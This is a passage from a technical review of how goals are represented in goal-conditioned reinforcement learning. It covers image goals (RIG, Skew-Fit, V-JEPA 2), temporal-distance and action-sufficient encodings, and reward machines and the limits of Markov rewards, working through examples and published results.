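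Rolf and Asada tried to derive that choice from rewards. Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, learns one function that turns the robot's surroundings into a goal and another that turns an action into an outcome in the same space, so that the distance between goal and outcome explains the reward. Given a reward for visually striking things, a simulated robot came to represent objects as goals and its own hand as the outcome to compare with them. They prove that any reward function can be rewritten in this way. This is a strong mathematical result, but it makes the method less informative about where goals come from, because a goal can be found behind any reward and the origin of the rewards remains unexplained.

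A more direct option is to make the whole camera image the goal. An engineer then doesn't have to pick out the hand or the puck, and a person can state a goal by supplying a photograph. But the robot also has to judge how close it is to the goal, and comparing images pixel by pixel works badly. For example, the 10 by 10 grid with the red and blue blocks can be drawn as an image with one pixel per cell. Moving the red block to an empty cell changes two pixels, the one it leaves and the one it enters, whether it moves one cell or nine. A robot that compares pixels therefore can't tell that the block is getting closer to its goal position until it arrives.

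Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, used one generative model to supply both the goals and the distance. The model is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image s into a short vector z, called a latent, and the decoder reconstructs the image from z. Training maximizes

log p(s | z) − β · KL(q(z | s) ‖ p(z))

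averaged over the encoder's random choice of z. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder when its distribution over latents, q(z | s), strays from a standard bell curve, p(z), and β sets how much this counts. As a result, a vector drawn at random from the bell curve usually decodes into a plausible image of the robot's surroundings. The system, called RIG, works as follows:

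1. The robot moves at random and collects images. Nair and colleagues used 100 images for a simulated reaching task and 10,000 for their other simulated tasks.
2. They train the autoencoder on these images and fit a bell curve to the resulting latents.
3. The robot draws a latent goal z_g from the curve. This is its "imagined" goal, and it doesn't need to decode it into an image.
4. It encodes each new camera image as z and acts, with reward −‖z − z_g‖, the negative distance between the two vectors.
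5. In training, it replaces some of the goals with states from later in the same attempt and others with fresh draws from the curve, and recalculates the rewards.
6. It updates its policy and periodically retrains the autoencoder on the images it has gathered.

After training, a person supplies a goal image, the encoder turns it into z_g, and the same policy pursues it. Step 5 can draw fresh goals because the reward is a distance, so the robot learns something about every goal from every attempt. With an all-or-nothing reward, an attempt would count as a failure for nearly all of the randomly drawn goals.

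In simulation, RIG did better than earlier methods on reaching and pushing, and came close to a learner that had access to the objects' true positions. With two pucks, it beat that learner. On a physical arm, RIG learned to reach from about an hour of experience. After about 25,000 steps of pushing practice, it left a puck 4.5 cm from its target on average over 15 trials, compared with 14.9 cm for a version of hindsight experience replay. Nair and colleagues had to adapt hindsight experience replay to images and gave it pixel distance as a reward, so the gap is mainly evidence against pixel distance. A separate test that changed only RIG's reward also favoured latent distance over pixel distance.

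### Giving rare images more weight

RIG's imagined goals resemble the images it has collected, and a robot that moves at random collects mostly uninteresting ones. If the door in front of the robot is nearly always shut, the autoencoder produces goal images of a shut door, and the robot gets little practice at opening it.

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, begin with a measure of what such an agent should achieve. If G is the goal and S the state the agent ends in, it should maximize

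I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S)

The entropy of the goals, H(G), is high when goals are diverse. H(G | S) is the uncertainty that remains about the agent's goal once its final state is known. The agent's score, H(G) − H(G | S), is high if it sets varied goals and reaches them, and zero if it ignores them. Goal-conditioned learning already reduces H(G | S), so Skew-Fit focuses on increasing H(G).

The robot retrains its generative model on a sample of past images skewed toward rare ones. Each image s gets weight q(s)^α, where q(s) is the current model's estimate of how common the image is and α lies between −1 and 0. Suppose 90 of 100 images show a shut door and 10 show an open one. With α = −1, each shut-door image gets weight 1/0.9 and each open-door image gets 1/0.1, so the two groups count equally. With α = −0.5, open doors rise from 10% of the sample to 25%. Values of α closer to 0 make the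 process slower but less dependent on the accuracy of q. The robot then draws its goals from the new model, sees more open doors, and repeats the process.

Pong and colleagues prove that the goals spread out evenly over all possible states in the limit. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's final states are at least as varied as its goals. This is a strong assumption for a robot that is still learning, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

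In the first experiment, the agent had a nearly perfect policy in a world of four rooms, to isolate the choice of goals. Its goals stayed close to the starting point without reweighting but spread through all four rooms with it. In a labyrinth, where a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to walk to its goals as well as choose them, Skew-Fit was the only method compared that made significant progress.

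A physical robot also learned to open a door from camera images alone. With RIG, it began to open the door only after five hours. With Skew-Fit added, it opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, and eventually reached a 95% success rate. The experiment trained only one robot policy with each method, so the exact hours mean little. Skew-Fit also did better in simulation, with six runs for each method. The sample images from those simulations show why, since the doors imagined without reweighting were always closed.

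### Planning towards a goal image

RIG and Skew-Fit learn a policy through hours of practice in one setting. By 2025, a robot could also use a photograph as a goal without practising the task, by planning with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will follow from an action. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video to predict the encodings of hidden parts of a clip, rather than their pixels. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the encoding will change after a given arm movement.

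To reach a goal image, the robot encodes both the goal and its current view. It considers many short sequences of movements, predicts the encoding each would lead to, and keeps the sequences whose predicted encodings are closest to the goal's. It then looks for better sequences similar to these, carries out the first movement of the best one, takes a new picture and plans again. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan because the robot does much of its computation at this stage, whereas RIG does most of its computation while training its policy.

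Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It picked and placed objects successfully in 65 to 80% of trials, depending on the object. This is impressive for a robot with no reward and no practice in either laboratory, and it makes learning from images much less demanding. But a person chose the goals, and for picking and placing also had to supply pictures of intermediate stages, such as the object in the gripper. The results also depended somewhat on the camera's position. They are evidence that image goals work well for control, but provide little evidence about how an agent might come up with its own goals.

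### Where image goals fall short

A photograph used as a goal specifies too much. If somebody wants the red block next to the blue one, any photograph they take shows only one of the 360 layouts that would satisfy them. It also fixes the shadows and the position of the robot's arm. If they take it in the morning and the robot works in the evening, no arm movement can remove the difference in brightness. An encoder could learn to ignore lighting, but training an autoencoder does little to encourage this, because brightness affects every pixel it must reconstruct and a small puck affects only a few.

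The distance between two latents is also a poor measure of how hard it is to get from one state to the other. Views from either side of a thin wall may look alike and have similar encodings, even though the robot has to go a long way round to get from one side to the other. Better encodings can reduce this problem, and some researchers train them to reflect temporal distance, the number of steps between states.

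Objects outside the robot's control make it harder to choose useful goals. Suppose a screen behind the door shows one of 50 pictures at random. A method that seeks varied images will treat each picture as a goal, but even a perfect policy will match a given picture only once in 50 attempts on average. Choosing goals by learning progress should help, since the robot never gets better at controlling the screen. But it can help only if the goal space separates the screen from the door, and a latent vector may mix the two.

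An agent may imagine a goal that it could reach in other situations but not in its current one. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) criticizes RIG for assuming that the robot can reach every state in its data at any time. A robot that has practised with a red puck on some days and a blue one on others may imagine a goal with the blue puck when only the red one is on the table.

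Finally, these agents depend on what they have already seen. Skew-Fit can make a rare event common, but only after the event has happened. In the simulated task of picking up a ball, the robot began to practise lifting only after it had lifted the ball a few times by accident. A gripper moving at random will lift a ball fairly often, but it would almost never build a tower of five blocks. An agent that understands language could at least be given such a tower as a goal, or describe one to itself, before it had seen one.

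## How much must the encoding of a goal preserve?

A good encoding of a goal should drop details such as the lighting in a photograph and keep only what the agent needs to act. Researchers disagree about what that is. Some encode a goal by its distance in steps from other states, and others keep whatever affects the choice of action. In mazes, an encoding made of random numbers has done as well as one made of exact distances.

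### Distance measured in steps

*Temporal distance* is the least number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another, so it accounts for walls and other obstacles. It can also differ by direction. A robot arm can knock over a tower of blocks with one push but needs many movements to rebuild it. The straight-line distance between two vectors is the same both ways, so it can't represent this difference.

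A *quasimetric* is a distance that need not be symmetric. It must still be nonnegative and zero from any state to itself, and a detour can't be shorter than the direct route: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a network whose outputs satisfy these conditions whatever it has learned.

Agents can learn temporal distances from recorded attempts. In *contrastive* learning, a network takes a state, an action and a possible goal, and learns to give higher scores to goals that the robot reached later in the same attempt than to goals from other attempts. The method is simple, but the scores reflect how the robot behaved when it collected the data. If the robot usually wandered for twelve steps between two points that are four steps apart, the network learns that they are far apart. *Multistep Quasimetric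 Learning* points out that earlier contrastive methods recover the distance under the recorded behaviour but not the shortest distance.

A value function for the best possible behaviour avoids this problem. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor γ, the best achievable value in a world without chance is

V*(s, g) = γ^d(s, g)

where d(s, g) is the temporal distance from s to g. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 means that the goal is two steps away. An agent that has learned the best value for every state and goal has therefore learned the temporal distances too.

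### A goal as a list of distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, encode a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. Take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, in which the agent moves one cell per step. If the goal is cell 4, the distances from cells 1 to 5 are

[3, 2, 1, 0, 1]

and this list is the goal's *dual representation*. It doesn't depend on how anyone describes the cells. Renaming them or photographing them would leave the distances unchanged.

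Park and colleagues prove that the list is sufficient for acting optimally. An agent in cell 2 can move to cell 1, whose entry is 3, or to cell 3, whose entry is 1, so it moves to cell 3, which has the lower entry. When actions have uncertain results, the agent picks the action with the highest expected value of γ^d(s′, g), where s′ is the next state. Since γ^d equals the best achievable value, an agent with a perfect value function would make the same choice. The proof assumes that the agent knows or can learn where its actions lead.

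They also prove that the list is unaffected by irrelevant noise. The proof assumes that every observation comes from exactly one underlying situation, and that the agent succeeds when its situation matches the goal's. A morning photograph and an evening photograph of the same blocks then have the same distances from everywhere, because any sequence of actions that achieves one achieves the other, so they get identical encodings. This result depends heavily on the second assumption, which already treats the two photographs as the same goal, and a robot that has only the photographs still has to learn which differences don't matter.

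A complete list is impractical when there are millions of states, so the agent can store distances from a few *landmarks* instead. With landmarks at cells 1 and 5, the encoding of cell 4 is [3, 1]. One way to estimate the distance from a state s to the goal is to add up the route through each landmark aᵢ and take the smallest sum:

estimate = minᵢ [d(aᵢ, s) + d(aᵢ, g)]

For an agent in cell 2, the sums are as follows.

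| Landmark | Distance to cell 2 | Distance to the goal, cell 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cell 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With landmarks only at cells 1 and 5, the estimated distance is 4 instead of the true 2, because both routes go to an end of the corridor and come back. A landmark at cell 3 corrects the estimate because it lies between the agent and the goal.

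Even so, [3, 1] contains enough information to identify the goal, since no other cell is three steps from cell 1. The difference between the agent's and the goal's distances from cell 1 would have given the right answer, 3 − 1 = 2. The error comes from how the formula uses the encoding. A neural network may likewise make poor use of an encoding that contains everything it needs.

### Results on 20 tasks

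Park and colleagues first tried exact distances on Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours on or off. They chose 64 random boards as landmarks and computed the number of presses needed to reach the goal from each. An agent trained with these distances learned faster and solved more puzzles than one trained on the boards themselves. Here the two descriptions contained the same information, so the improvement came from how that information was represented.

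For larger problems they approximate the distances. They train a network to compute

V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g)

where ψ(s) and φ(g) are vectors for the state and the goal, and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector φ(g), usually 256 numbers long, becomes the goal's encoding, and they train a separate policy that receives it in place of the goal. All training uses a fixed dataset, with no new practice.

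Park and colleagues tested their encoding on 20 tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated tasks for agents that learn from recorded data. Thirteen of the tasks supply exact positions and angles, and the other seven supply only camera images. They compared the encoding with raw goals and four other learned encodings, using three learning algorithms. GCIVL learns a value function and then imitates the recorded actions that the function rates highly, CRL uses a contrastive score, and GCFBC imitates the recorded behaviour. On the 13 tasks with exact states, replacing raw goals with their encoding raised average success from 34% to 41% with GCIVL, from 33% to 39% with CRL and from 20% to 23% with GCFBC.

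These averages hide a large difference between tasks. Eight of the thirteen involve moving a simulated body through a maze or dribbling a ball, and in the other five a robot arm moves cubes and other objects or presses buttons. Averaging the published scores separately gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Movement, raw goal | Movement, dual | Robot arm, raw goal | Robot arm, dual |
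|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIVL | 36.8 | 36.0 | 30.4 | 49.8 |
| CRL | 46.0 | 45.9 | 11.0 | 27.2 |
| GCFBC | 27.8 | 31.1 | 7.8 | 10.8 |

With GCIVL and CRL, the whole improvement comes from the robot arm tasks. Success rates on individual movement tasks did change. With GCIVL, for example, success in a large maze rose from 16% to 28%, but success at dribbling fell from 47% to 31%.

With camera images, the dual encoding did at least as well as the alternatives on five of the seven tasks. It scored zero on two button puzzles that agents with raw goal images solved 22% and 65% of the time. Because of these two failures, it averaged 30% over all seven tasks, compared with 38% for raw images. Park and colleagues attribute the failures to processing the goal separately from the current view. A network given both raw images can stack them and compare them pixel by pixel from the start, which a separate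 goal encoding prevents. When they made the raw-image agent process the images separately, it also scored zero. The failures are therefore evidence against encoding a goal independently of the current state, but they provide little evidence about temporal distance.

A separate test on three tasks added noise to the goals after training, and the dual encoding was more robust to it than raw goals were. This supports the theorem about noise, though random errors in a list of positions are a simpler disturbance than changes in lighting.

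### The right value and the wrong action

When the agent is in cell 3 of the corridor, cells 1 and 5 are both two steps away, so an encoding that keeps only the distance to the goal is 2 for either one. That distance is all the agent needs to compute the value of its situation. But it has to go left to reach cell 1 and right to reach cell 5, and the encoding no longer distinguishes the two goals.

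Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, use an example like this to argue that preserving value need not preserve the right action. They call an encoding Z *action-sufficient* if

I(A; G | S, Z) = 0

where S is the state, G the goal and A the best action. The expression measures how much more the full goal reveals about the best action once the state and the encoding are known. They define *value-sufficient* in the same way, with the value V in place of A.

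If an encoding is value-sufficient, the information about actions that it loses is

I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

or what the goal would add to the value, minus what the encoding adds to it. With the agent in cell 3 and the two goals equally likely, knowing the goal settles a choice between left and right, which is worth one bit. The distance adds nothing to the value, so the encoding loses the whole bit, and no amount of training can restore it. An encoding of −2 for cell 1 and +2 for cell 5 would lose nothing.

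Hyeon and colleagues checked this in a small world where they could compute everything exactly. An agent on a 4 by 4 grid carries a red or blue cube to a target cell, using four movements and the actions "pick" and "place". They compared 2,000 randomly generated encodings and four that they designed themselves:

| Encoding | Information lost about actions | Information lost about value |
|---|---|---|
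| Full relative positions | 0 | 0 |
| Directions without distances | 0.0003 | 0.99 |
| Distances without directions | 0.08 | 0 |
| Value only | 0.23 | 0 |

The agent's success depended much more on what the encoding preserved about actions than on what it preserved about value. Directions were enough for the agent to do well, even though they leave out distances. The agent's design helps explain this result, because it chose its actions by averaging the best actions for all goals that shared an encoding. An encoding that mixes goals with different best actions therefore makes such an agent hesitate.

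The robot experiments are a stronger test. They use a hierarchical agent, in which a high-level policy picks a subgoal 25 steps ahead and a low-level policy tries to reach it. The high-level policy outputs the subgoal's encoding, so the low-level policy acts on whatever that encoding preserves. In HIQL, a widely used method of this kind, the encoding comes from training the value function. Hyeon and colleagues instead train the encoding together with the low-level policy, to predict good actions in the data. They prove that the information such an encoding loses about actions is at most

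average prediction loss − H(A | S, G)

where H(A | S, G) is the uncertainty that remains about the action even when the goal is fully known. As the policy's predictions approach the best possible ones, the loss of information approaches zero. The proof assumes data from an optimal agent, which the method only approximates by giving more weight to the better recorded actions.

Success rates with the two encodings were as follows, in per cent:

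| Task | Encoding trained on value | Encoding trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 |
| Everyday objects | 56 | 78 |
| Cubes, from camera images | 5 | 53 |

When Hyeon and colleagues supplied perfect subgoals, the low-level policy with the value-trained encoding still did much worse, so poor subgoals don't explain the gap. The value function had also learned, since its estimates rose towards the goal along nearly all of each optimal path.

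Raw subgoals, which lose no information, didn't work well either. The agent succeeded with them on 27% of two-cube trials and 23% of three-cube trials. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes subgoals harder for the high-level policy to predict. On the easiest task, the choice of encoding matters less than the choice of algorithm, and an agent with no hierarchy succeeded 69% of the time.

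*Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2018) had already based encodings on actions, training them so that two goals are close together if reaching them takes similar actions. The newer work adds a precise account of what goes wrong when an encoding isn't based on actions.

### Getting actions back out of distances

The agent can't use the value of its present state alone to distinguish left from right, but it can use the values of neighbouring states. *Dual Advantage Fields* (Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose actions directly from a dual encoding. In the product ψ(s) · φ(g), the value rises fastest when ψ(s) changes in the direction of the goal's vector φ(g), so an action is good if it changes ψ(s) in that direction.

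In the corridor, let ψ(s) be a list of five numbers with a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 elsewhere, and let φ(g) list each cell's distance to the goal, cell 4, with a minus sign: [−3, −2, −1, 0, −1]. Their dot product is then minus the agent's distance to the goal. Moving right from cell 2 changes ψ(s) by [0, −1, 1, 0, 0], which changes the product by 2 − 1 = +1. Moving left changes ψ(s) by [1, −1, 0, 0, 0], which changes the product by −3 + 2 = −1, so the agent should move right.

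Zemtsov and colleagues train an extra network to predict how each action changes ψ(s). They report better overall results on the 20 OGBench tasks with exact states. In one task, an arm has to grasp a cube before carrying it to a target. When the gripper was near the cube, their method directed it towards the cube, while a strong hierarchical method directed it towards the target.

Park and colleagues also tried taking actions straight from their value function. This worked less well than training a separate policy on the encoding on five of six tasks, but in the large maze it raised the success rate from 28% to 58%. An encoding can apparently contain the right distances and still be difficult to use for choosing actions. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) addresses this by training encodings to fit both the temporal distances and the effects of single actions.

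### Exact, learned and random encodings

If a policy needs temporal distances, giving it perfect ones should help. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, using OGBench mazes, where a program can compute the shortest path between any two cells. They replaced the learned dual encoding with exact distances from up to 256 landmarks and changed nothing else.

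They found no clear difference in six of nine comparisons. In the other three, exact distances did better by 6.4 percentage points, better by 19.5, and worse by 8.2. They then added increasing noise to the distances. To measure its effect, they estimated distances through landmarks with the same smallest-sum formula as in the corridor and checked whether the estimates still ranked goals from near to far. With the heaviest noise on distant goals, the estimates ranked those goals in roughly reverse order, yet success in the large maze fell by only 5 or 6 points, which could be due to chance.

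Finally, they gave each maze cell a list of random numbers, which identifies the goal but contains nothing about distance. The task they studied most closely is antmaze-large, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a spot in a large maze. With GCIVL, success rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Encoding of the goal | Extra encoding of the agent's position | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw goal | No | 15.7 |
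| Learned distances | No | 32.2 |
| Exact distances | No | 30.0 |
| Random numbers | No | 31.9 |
| Raw goal | Yes | 71.0 |
| Learned distances | Yes | 83.9 |

The "extra encoding" describes the agent's position rather than its goal. The robot observes 29 numbers, only two of which give its position. Sakib and colleagues add 256 more, the sines and cosines of 128 random combinations of those two coordinates. This needs no map, and it raised success from 32.2% to 83.9% with the learned goal encoding. Attaching random numbers to the agent's own cell also worked, and raised success by nearly 40 points more than attaching the same numbers to the goal.

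They looked for simpler explanations, but a wider policy network made no difference, and rescaling the two coordinates cut success to 7.1%. Slowly varying waves, about eight maze cells long, worked best. This suggests that it helps to give nearby positions similar encodings, as well as to give distant ones different encodings. They say the exact mechanism is still an open question.

The choice of goal encoding still affected the results. With the position encoding, learned distances added 12.9 points over the raw goal. Without it, all three goal encodings roughly doubled the raw goal's 15.7%. The raw goal includes the robot's joint angles, while the exact and random encodings depend only on the maze cell. Leaving out the joint angles may explain the improvement, which would fit Park and colleagues' argument for discarding irrelevant detail.

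Exact distances can also help a network built to use them. Most policies receive the state and the goal encoding side by side. Sakib and colleagues also tried *cross-attention*, in which the current state determines how much weight each landmark gets. This added 33.2 points with exact distances but only 3.9 with learned ones. The network mostly attended to landmarks near the goal, so it wasn't following the smallest-sum formula. Giving it random numbers instead of distances would show whether the distances themselves caused the gain.

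The position encoding may mainly make up for a weakness in GCIVL. In the same maze, CRL already succeeded 82.2% of the time with learned distances and no position encoding, and describing position by exact distances raised its success by only 9.2 points. The experiments also cover only navigation with exact states. Position encodings gave no benefit in simple mazes where a moving point replaces the robot, since the point's coordinates already make up most of the observation. Cross-attention did slightly worse than the usual arrangement when a robot arm had to move a cube.

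### A goal relative to the agent

An agent can also encode the goal relative to its current state. In the corridor, this means subtracting the agent's cell number from the goal's. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a space learned by a contrastive method. They encode the target and what the agent has achieved so far, such as the current position of an object it has to push, as vectors. The policy receives the direction and length of the difference between the two vectors, plus the full state.

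Their agents practise as they learn, so their data improve with their behaviour. During practice, the policy aims at previously visited states that seem to lead towards the goal. After training, it aims at the goal itself. The policy ended with a higher success rate than the ordinary contrastive method on seven of nine tasks. In the easiest of three tasks where an arm pushes a cylinder, success rose from 4.4% to 55.4%, and to 74.2% when the agent practised on final goals only. A policy with raw goals and an equally large network reached 4.7%. But on a task where a four-legged robot pushes a ball, success fell from 22.6% to 12.9%. Practising on final goals brought it back to 21.4%, so the choice of practice targets seems to have caused most of the loss.

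This is good evidence that the form of a goal matters for pushing, even if it matters little in the mazes that Sakib and colleagues studied. But a relative encoding changes how the policy receives both the goal and the current situation, so the result doesn't show which of the two original encodings limited the agent's performance.

### Which claims can hold together?

The example with two opposite goals is consistent with the proof that dual encodings are sufficient. Cells 1 and 5 are equally far from cell 3, but their distances from all five cells are [0, 1, 2, 3, 4] and [4, 3, 2, 1, 0], so a dual encoding can tell them apart. An encoding can confuse them if it preserves only the distance from the agent's current cell. HIQL's encoding takes the current state as an input and can lose information in this way. Hyeon and colleagues criticise value-based encodings in general, but their robot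 experiments test HIQL's version, so the results are not direct evidence against dual encodings.

Two valid proofs seem to conflict over noise because they define success differently. Both concern an encoding that depends only on the goal and gives the right value from every state. Hyeon and colleagues prove that such an encoding must distinguish every pair of goals, even those that differ only in irrelevant details, while Park and colleagues prove that it discards those details. In Hyeon and colleagues' proof, the agent succeeds only in a state identical to the goal, so morning and evening photographs of the same scene are different goals, whereas Park and colleagues' proof treats them as the same goal. A designer who wants the encoding to ignore lighting therefore has to start with the goal-achievement function, which defines success.

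The random numbers are also compatible with action sufficiency, because they differ from cell to cell and so still determine which way the agent should go. The noisy distances almost certainly determine this too, because the noise was fixed before training and each cell still has its own list. Sakib and colleagues changed how the encodings were arranged but kept the information about which cell was the goal. They did not test an encoding that merged goals on opposite sides of the maze, which action sufficiency predicts would fail.

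The evidence doesn't support the claim that more accurate distances generally lead to better control. In mazes they mostly didn't, and Park and colleagues' own scores show almost no average gain on movement tasks with GCIVL or CRL. Their Lights Out experiment is weaker support than it looks, because they used distances to encode the current board as well as the goal. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the better encoding of the current board.

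It is still unclear how much a goal encoding must preserve for robot arms. Dual encodings clearly helped there, but this may have been because they arrange goals by distance, drop irrelevant detail, or just give the network numbers that are easier to use. Repeating the comparison of exact, learned and random encodings on the cube tasks would help separate these explanations.

None of these encodings makes a goal easier for a person to state. Nobody can write down 256 temporal distances, so a person still has to supply an example of the finished state. The same method could in principle encode a relation, such as "red next to blue". The distance from any layout to that goal would be the smallest number of moves to any of the 360 layouts that satisfy it, and a list of such distances would not favour one of those layouts over another. But to compute these distances, the agent would first need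 a goal-achievement function that recognises all 360 layouts.

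## Which goals cannot be written as a set of states?

The encodings compared so far all stand for states that the agent should reach. The goal "Open the yellow door after you open a purple door", which Colas and colleagues mention, doesn't fit this pattern. If doors stay open once the agent has opened them, both doors end up open whichever it opened first, so no test of the final state can separate success from failure. A reward computed at each step can, if it is 1 for the step from "only purple open" to "both open" and 0 for every other step.

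If the doors swing shut behind the agent, the current state no longer shows whether it has opened the purple door. After opening that door and coming back, the agent faces two shut doors, exactly as it did at the start. Success now depends on the agent's *history*, the sequence of everything it has observed and done.

### Adding a memory

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, handle such goals with a small automaton. A *reward machine* has a finite number of internal states, moves between them when certain events happen, and pays a reward on each move. The two doors need four machine states, if opening yellow first spoils the attempt:

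| Machine state | When purple opens | When yellow opens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to "purple opened", reward 0 | Go to "failed", reward 0 |
| Purple opened | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "achieved", reward 1 |
| Achieved | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Failed | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

A more lenient reading lets the agent open yellow early, as long as it opens yellow again after purple. Opening yellow before purple then leaves the machine at "start". The sentence fits both readings, so somebody has to choose between them, as with "next to".

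The agent can reuse experience because it has access to the machine's rules as well as its rewards. Opening a door has the same physical effect whatever state the machine is in, so a step recorded at "start" can also train the agent for "purple opened". Hindsight relabelling similarly relies on the fact that changing the goal doesn't change the physical effects of actions. Toro Icarte and colleagues found in their experiments that agents that used the machine's structure learned from less experience and ended with better policies.

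The goal in the door example can be written as a set of states if the agent's state includes the reward machine's state. The set then contains every combined state in which the machine is at "achieved". The same is true of any goal that a reward machine can express, so whether such a goal counts as a set of states depends on what the designers include in the state.

The added memory enlarges the state space. With four machine states, a world of 10,000 states becomes one of 40,000. How fast the memory grows depends on the goal. To visit 20 places in a fixed order, the agent only has to track how many it has visited, which takes 21 machine states. To visit them in any order, it has to track which ones it has visited, which takes 2²⁰ machine states, or about a million.

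Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, consider an animal that must visit several places in order, each within a time limit after the last. They say that a standard state space for this task would generally need to be exponentially large, with a variable for each place and a timer for each interval. That seems too pessimistic, because if a missed deadline ends the attempt, one counter for the places visited and one timer for the current interval are enough. Ten places with limits of 20 steps would then need fewer than 200 machine states.

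Reward machines have finite memory, so they cannot represent every goal. For example, no reward machine can check that an agent has pressed a left button exactly as often as a right one in an episode of unlimited length, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. A reward machine can check this if the episode's length is capped, but the machine must again be larger.

### Goals to maintain, avoid and maximise

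Linear temporal logic is a compact notation for goals about histories. It adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬). F p means p holds at some point, G p means p always holds, and p U q means q eventually holds and p holds until then. In the table, "near" means the red block is next to the blue one, and "purple" and "yellow" mean the agent is opening that door.

| Goal | Formula | When the outcome is known |
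|---|---|---|
| Get red next to blue | F near | On success, as soon as they are adjacent |
| Keep red next to blue | G near | On failure, as soon as they separate |
| Never let red be next to blue | G ¬near | On failure, as soon as they are adjacent |
| Open purple, then yellow | (¬yellow U purple) ∧ F yellow | As soon as yellow opens |

Goals to maintain something and goals to avoid something have the same form. A machine with two states can track either one by switching to "failed" at the first violation. Whether the agent can recognise success depends on whether the episode ends. In an episode of 50 steps, the agent succeeds if the machine hasn't switched by the end. If the episode never ends, no finite history is enough to establish that the agent has achieved the goal. A designer can still penalise violations, but the agent can never mark the goal as done and choose another.

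Goals to maximise something have a different problem. "Put the blocks as far apart as possible" corresponds to a set of states on the 10 by 10 grid, the four layouts with the blocks in opposite corners. But someone has to work out the maximum first, and the set treats blocks that are almost in opposite corners the same as blocks that are touching. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, raise a similar objection using a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, nothing distinguishes an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Extra memory doesn't help, because the goal doesn't rank the failures.

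### Behaviour that no Markov reward can single out

Rewards can express more than satisfying sets because they can rank outcomes. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Every satisfying set can be turned into a Markov reward that is 1 when the agent enters the set and 0 otherwise. So if no Markov reward can express a task, no set of states can either, unless someone changes what the state includes.

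Abel and colleagues treat a task as a set of acceptable policies, each of which always picks the same action in a given state. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns more from the starting state than every unacceptable one. They prove that for some environments and sets of policies, no Markov reward does this. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward ranks all four above the rest.

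A smaller case is easy to prove. An agent alternates between room A and room B whatever it does. In each room it presses a red or a green button, and the task is to press different colours in the two rooms. Let w_A and w_B be the total number of visits to each room, with later visits discounted. The agent's choices don't affect these numbers. If r(A, red) is the reward for pressing red in room A, and so on, the two acceptable policies have the values

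V(red, green) = w_A r(A, red) + w_B r(B, green)

V(green, red) = w_A r(A, green) + w_B r(B, red)

and the two unacceptable ones have

V(red, red) = w_A r(A, red) + w_B r(B, red)

V(green, green) = w_A r(A, green) + w_B r(B, green)

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of the two unacceptable ones, because both sums contain the same four terms. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable one, the first total would be larger, so no choice of rewards works. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount, or the rules for moving between the two states, doesn't help.

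A reward can express a slightly different task in the same rooms, where every policy is acceptable except pressing green in both. A reward of 1 for red and 0 for green puts all three acceptable policies above the fourth, though pressing red in both rooms earns the most. If the three also had to earn the same amount, the task would again be impossible to express. The two policies that press the same colour in both rooms together earn as much as the two that press different colours, so the fourth policy would have to earn that amount too.

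*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for a set of policies to be the best ones under some Markov reward. Each state must have a list of best actions, and the set must consist of all the policies that pick only from those lists, in any combination. In the two rooms, accepting red-green and green-red puts both colours on both lists, so the set must also include red-red and green-green. The condition also excludes goals that require randomness. No Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because always playing rock would have to be just as good.

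Abel and colleagues also estimated how often such failures occur. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked each set with an algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. At almost every setting, some sets had no such reward, so the problem is not confined to contrived cases. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The sets were random rather than sampled from what people want from robots, so these rates are weak evidence of how often designers will encounter the problem.

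Adding memory to the state solves the two-room case. If the state includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing a different colour from last time is Markov. The agent alternates between the rooms, so it ends up pressing one colour in A and the other in B. Similarly, adding the previous direction of movement to the state allows a Markov reward to express "always move in the same direction".

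### Five conditions on preferences

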